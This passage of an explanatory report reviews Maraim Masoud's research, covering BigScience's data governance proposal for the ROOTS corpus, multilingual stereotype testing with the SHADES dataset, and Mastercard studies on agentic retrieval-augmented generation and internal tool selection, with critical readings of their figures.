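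This defence is reasonable for a one-year research project but less convincing as a basis for data governance, which has to continue for as long as anyone holds the data. Under the draft agreement, for example, disputes go first to a resolution process run by the "BigScience Community", whose organised work largely ended in May 2022. In a survey at the end of the project, most of those who suggested changes wanted more steering, more funding and the chance to join earlier. Only 24 of the more than 1,200 people who had registered answered, so the survey is weak evidence of what participants thought in general.

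Outside criticism concerned the contents of the corpus. According to The Decoder's *Dataset search engine aims to increase transparency of language models*, the search tool revealed sensitive data and racist expressions. This is evidence that the filtering was incomplete. It also supports the argument for making corpora searchable, since outsiders could not have found this material in a corpus they could not inspect.

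### Removing data and repeating experiments

BigScience promised both reproducible research and respect for removal requests, but the two are hard to combine. Repeating a training run exactly requires the same text, and each removal changes the corpus. Keeping an unaltered copy so that researchers can repeat the run would defeat the purpose of the removal.

Jernite and colleagues reply that reproducible research doesn't require open data. They suggest publishing standard statistics and visualisations of a corpus, which don't reveal the full text, and giving researchers access for specific purposes. An outsider could then check a claim about how much Arabic the corpus contains, for example, but couldn't retrain the model.

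Removing text affects some experiments more than others. Deleting one column from a corpus as large as ROOTS would probably not measurably change a model's average translation score, but it could make a study of whether the model had memorised that column impossible to repeat. In effect, the proposal reduces reproducibility somewhat to give people control over their text, which seems fair when the text is personal.

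### Related work in 2026

Later research addresses the same problems, often using other datasets as examples. *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites the ROOTS paper when discussing rights and data boundaries, but the citation doesn't show that anyone has adopted the 2022 scheme.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers whether communities can govern training data as a shared resource. Its favourable example is Common Voice, a multilingual speech corpus of recordings that volunteers dedicate to the public domain. Common Voice avoids the main problem with OSCAR because its contributors choose to take part. The paper contrasts it with LAION-5B, a large open set of images and captions that began without monitoring or graduated sanctions, which are penalties that become more severe with repeated breaches. BigScience's draft agreement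 also lacks graduated sanctions. A party that breaks the rules has 30 days to fix the breach, after which the other party can end the agreement.

Court cases have since made it more important to record where data came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a British lawsuit by the photo agency Getty Images over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty's main claim about training largely fell away because there was no proof that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. The 2022 proposal would make such facts easier to establish because every host and modeler would have signed for the data.

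On a remaining claim, the court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of the training images because it does not store or reproduce them. Under that reasoning, a rights-holder who got a work removed from a dataset would have little basis in this part of British copyright law to demand changes to a model already trained on it. In the United States, a California federal court held in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Neither ruling creates a general duty to ask writers for consent, so the consent the 2022 proposal called for would still depend largely on agreements that developers choose to sign.

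## Bias evaluation and research at Mastercard, 2022 to 2026

BigScience also needed ways to test a multilingual model for social bias, but almost all existing tests were in English. *You Reap What You Sow* (Talat, Névéol and colleagues, 2022), a position paper that BigScience published at a workshop in May 2022, explains why such tests don't transfer well to other languages. Masoud is one of its 16 authors. The paper lists Masoud at the Adapt Centre, Trinity College Dublin, although the governance paper, presented a month later, lists them as an independent researcher.

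### Why translated bias tests fail

A common bias test uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One sentence expresses a stereotype and the other doesn't. If a model regularly assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, testers take this as evidence of bias.

Translating an English bias test into another language is difficult. Machine translation makes errors and can add biases of its own, while good human translation is slow and needs skilled people. Grammar also differs between languages. Many English tests of gender bias check whether a model connects a profession with "he" or "she", which doesn't work in a language without gendered pronouns, even if its speakers hold the same stereotypes. In languages where the word for a profession has a gender, the translator has to choose one, which may give away the answer.

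Even a perfectly translated bias test might measure the wrong stereotypes. Talat and colleagues give the example of parental leave. The idea that it is for mothers is a stereotype in the United States but not in Sweden, where both parents share the leave. A Swedish translation of the test would measure an American stereotype and could miss the ones that Swedish speakers hold.

The paper's table of the largest language models of the time cites a bias evaluation for only seven of its 24 entries. It cites none for the two models labelled multilingual.

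Talat and colleagues make three main recommendations:

- **Documentation.** Researchers should state which groups and languages a test covers, what it can't measure, and who wrote and annotated it, since annotators' identities affect what they consider offensive.
- **Targets beyond gender.** Tests should cover more kinds of bias, and combinations of them. In India, for example, people of the same caste can have very different experiences depending on their class and gender.
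- **Attention to cultural difference.** Researchers should build datasets for other cultures from the start, together with people who have experienced the harms in question.

The last recommendation is the hardest to follow because Talat and colleagues also want datasets that are comparable across languages. A stereotype that exists in only one country is culturally specific, but it gives researchers little to compare elsewhere. The paper does not resolve this problem. Its advice has also had limited effect, as *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that many studies still use machine-translated English tests.

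### How SHADES collected stereotypes

Several of the same researchers, including Masoud, tried to put the recommendations into practice. *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 304 stereotypes in 16 languages. The paper lists 37 regions where people recognise these stereotypes, while the abstract on the ACL Anthology's page *Maraim Masoud* gives 20.

The project began with 20 speakers of eight languages and grew to 43 people. Each language had at least two contributors, one of them a native speaker. They started from a list of identities, such as gender, age, profession and political affiliation, and wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. They translated these into English, which all of them spoke, and from English into the other languages. Contributors then marked whether people in the regions they knew would recognise each stereotype.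 A Hindi speaker, for example, submitted the idea that children are pure at heart, and contributors marked it as familiar in more than 30 regions.

Every stereotype appears in all 16 languages, with labels showing where it applies. This partly resolves the conflict between cultural difference and comparability. Translation still lost some detail. For example, many languages had no idiomatic way to distinguish a "natural blonde" from someone with dyed hair, so the team dropped the word "natural".

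To turn the stereotypes into tests, contributors also wrote 443 contrasting statements, such as "Girls like blue" for "Boys like blue". Members with linguistic training then made templates that let researchers swap one group for another. This is fairly simple in English, but in French the adjective has to change too, so "nice" is *gentilles* for women and *gentils* for men. The templates therefore have tags for the gender and number that each gap requires.

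The contributor statement credits Masoud with conceptualization and curating data in Arabic and English. Hamdan Al-Ali and Jad Doughman also curated the Arabic data. Of the 37 regions in SHADES, 19 are Arab countries, and three people are unlikely to know all of them equally well. Masader has 29 dialect categories, but SHADES treats Arabic as one language, so it can't show whether a model handles a stereotype differently in Moroccan and Iraqi Arabic.

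### What the tests showed

For models that simply continue a text, Mitchell and colleagues compared the probabilities of the stereotype and its contrast:

score = log P(S | B) / |S| − log P(C | B) / |C|

Here B is the opening the two sentences share, S and C are the tokens that differ, and |S| and |C| are the numbers of tokens in each. For "Boys like blue" and "Boys like pink", B is "Boys like", S is "blue" and C is "pink". If a model gave "blue" a probability of 2% and "pink" 1%, and each was a single token, the score would be the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, and a positive score means the model favours the stereotype.

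The paper's detailed results compare the Qwen2 and Llama 3 model families on gender stereotypes in English and Chinese. The highest average was 0.43, for the largest Qwen2 model on Chinese stereotypes about women and girls. If the scores use natural logarithms, the stereotyped wording was roughly 1.5 times as probable per token. On Chinese stereotypes about men and boys, the smallest Qwen2 model averaged 0.1 and Llama 3 averaged −0.11, which means Llama 3 gave the contrasting wording a slightly higher probability.

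When the sentences differ in their first word, as in "Boys like blue" and "Girls like blue", the score partly depends on how often sentences begin with "boys" or "girls", which has nothing to do with the colour.

Among the 16 languages, the pattern of scores differed significantly between 98.33% of language pairs for BLOOM, 96.67% for Llama 3 and 100% for Qwen2. This is good evidence that results in English can't substitute for results in other languages. It doesn't show which language has the most bias, because a statistically significant difference can be small and tokenizers divide text in some languages into more pieces than in others.

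Mitchell and colleagues also asked five chat models, in each language, whether a statement reflected a stereotype and whether they agreed with it. Aya-101, a model designed for many languages, recognised most of the stereotypes. Mistral and Bloomz, the chat version of BLOOM, mostly answered that the statements did not reflect stereotypes. Bloomz also tended to answer "no" whether it was asked if it agreed or disagreed with a statement, so its answers may reflect a bias towards "no" more than any consistent position.

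The paper reports that the models consistently failed to give meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Marathi. The Arabic result is hard to interpret because, according to the paper's own list, neither Llama 3 nor Mistral supports the language. The models also often replied with an English "yes" or "no" whatever the language of the question, and a program looking only for the Arabic words would have counted those replies as unclear. The appendix contradicts the main text on Hindi, reporting a clear "yes" at least 60% of the time on the recognition question.

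Requests for help with ordinary tasks were more revealing. In Brazilian Portuguese, chat models often objected to openly insulting statements, such as one about blondes being stupid. But when a user asked for help with an essay arguing that men are better suited to science and engineering, Mistral supplied supporting arguments. Only asking models for their opinions could therefore miss much of the problem. These are a few selected examples from models that are now old, so they show how to use the dataset but provide little evidence about current systems.

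### Limits and release

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the list of stereotypes is incomplete for every language and may leave out those known mainly to minorities within a region. The contributors were mostly middle-class men in their mid-twenties, and the team names Sub-Saharan Africa as a gap. Some statements, such as common sayings, need a different kind of test. A model should assign a high probability to "Boys will be boys" because people often use it, and doing so doesn't make the model biased.

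A public list of stereotypes could spread them further, especially if developers used it as training data, so users have to agree to use SHADES only for evaluation and analysis. Arabic is among nine languages with stricter access conditions, because the dataset would make up a larger share of the text available in those languages. These restrictions are similar to the controlled access in the BigScience governance proposal, and both become less effective once copies circulate.

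### Searching financial documents

SHADES lists Masoud as an independent researcher, although they were already at Mastercard when it appeared. Masoud's next two papers came from that job and cover a different subject, how to make LLMs useful inside a large company. Both list Masoud at Mastercard in Ireland and describe work by student interns with Mastercard staff. Masoud is the sixth of seven authors on one and the third of five on the other, and neither paper describes what each person did.

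In *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Fintech*, Cook, Osuagwu and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built to answer employees' questions from internal documents. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to an LLM, which uses them to write an answer. The method is difficult to apply at Mastercard because information on one topic is often spread across several documents, and teams use the same acronym for different things. "CMA", for example, could mean "Consumer Management Application" or "Cardholder Management Architecture". Regulations also prevent the company from sending the documents to outside services.

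The standard system in the comparison rewrites the question as search terms, searches once and summarises the results. The new system divides the work among several agents, software components that each have one task, and an "orchestrator" coordinates them. The paper's example is a question about how to calculate CVaR, a measure of potential losses, within IRRBB, a framework for interest rate risk in banking.

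One agent decides whether the question needs a search or only a summary of the conversation. Another expands the acronyms and rewrites the question. A retriever then finds the closest passages, and a summary agent writes an answer using only those passages. A checking agent scores the answer from 0 to 10. If the score is low, the system runs narrower searches, such as "CVaR formula", re-ranks the results and tries again. If that also fails, it searches more broadly, and if it still has no good answer, it tells the user that it is uncertain.

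The team tested both systems on 1,624 documents. An LLM wrote questions from randomly chosen passages, and 85 remained after automatic and manual checks. The team also chose 17 questions by hand, which had 33 relevant sources in total.

| Measure | Standard system | System with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct source in the top five results (85 questions) | 54.12% | 62.35% |
| Average answer score out of 10 (85 questions) | 6.35 | 7.04 |
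| Relevant sources found (17 questions) | 22 of 33 | 23 of 33 |
| Average time per question | 0.79 seconds | 5.02 seconds |

The system with agents found the correct source for 53 of the 85 questions, compared with 46 for the standard system, and took more than six times as long. Manual inspection found six more cases where the system with agents had retrieved the right content from a different document, which raised its result to 69.41%. The paper reports three such cases for the standard system and an adjusted result of 58.82%, but adding three cases to the original 46 gives 57.65%.

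The improvement is encouraging but uncertain, because a difference of seven questions is small and the paper has no significance test. The LLM that scored the answers was also from the same Llama 3.1 8B family as the one that wrote them. Cook and colleagues attribute the gain to the agents for acronyms and narrower searches, but they didn't test the system with one agent removed at a time. In the hand-picked set, the new system found all seven sources for questions about procedures, up from four, but only three of seven for questions about acronyms, down from four. The narrower searches therefore seem more promising than the acronym agent.

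An employee looking up a procedure would probably accept a five-second wait for a better answer. The delay would matter more if the search were one of many steps in an automated process.

### Choosing the right internal tool

LLMs can also call tools, which are software functions that fetch data or carry out an action. A large company may have hundreds of them, many with similar names. For example, two Mastercard services might both offer a function called "getConsentDetails" but apply to different countries or require different permissions. If a model picks the wrong one, the task can fail without anyone noticing, or the model can break a company policy.

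*ScaleCall* (Osuagwu, Cook and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of finding the right tool for a user's request. Embedding search converts the request and each tool's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the ten tools whose numbers are most similar to the request's. This is fast because the tools need converting only once, but it can confuse tools that have similar descriptions but do different things. In the other method, an LLM reads those ten descriptions together and reorders them.

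The team tested both on a copy of ToolRet, a public benchmark, with 7,961 tasks and 44,453 tools. The table gives average scores out of 100, which are higher when the right tools rank nearer the top. Some tests added an instruction describing what the tool should do.

| Method | Request only | Request and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 16.92 | 26.30 |
| Re-ranking by Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.35 | 23.82 |
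| Re-ranking by Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 19.25 | 28.72 |

Re-ranking with the larger model gave the best results, but only by two or three points, and the smaller model made the order worse. Adding an instruction helped far more than changing the method. This gain may be hard to reproduce in practice, because the benchmark's instructions can closely match the tool descriptions. In the paper's example, the instruction describes a tool that resizes an image to a specified width and height, which is almost exactly how the correct tool's description begins. An employee who doesn't know the tools would probably write something vaguer.

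The comparison is also not a fair test of re-ranking. When the LLM took too long, as it often did, the system returned the embedding search results. Osuagwu and colleagues acknowledge that much of the reported re-ranking performance is therefore that of the embedding search. Re-ranking also can't recover a tool missing from the first ten results. Even with instructions, those results included every tool a task needed only about 30% of the time, averaged over the benchmark's three parts. Improving the embedding search would probably help more.

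Osuagwu and colleagues recommend embedding search where speed matters. They report using an extended version of the re-ranking method with two of Mastercard's own tool collections, but give no accuracy figures for it. They also recommend permission checks before a tool runs but do not test how well such checks work, an omission that matters more for a payments company than a few points on a benchmark.

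### Public statements and latest known position

The CSAuthors page *Maraim Masoud* lists the BigScience and Mastercard papers under one person. Masoud's only known individual talk is "Building an Enterprise Ready AI Ecosystem", listed for 28 November 2024 on the Women in Technology page *Maraim Masoud*. Masoud has no known solo talk, post or interview about data governance, bias or AI risk. No new paper or change of job is known from 2026, so Masoud's latest known position is at Mastercard in Ireland, as of the papers from late 2025.
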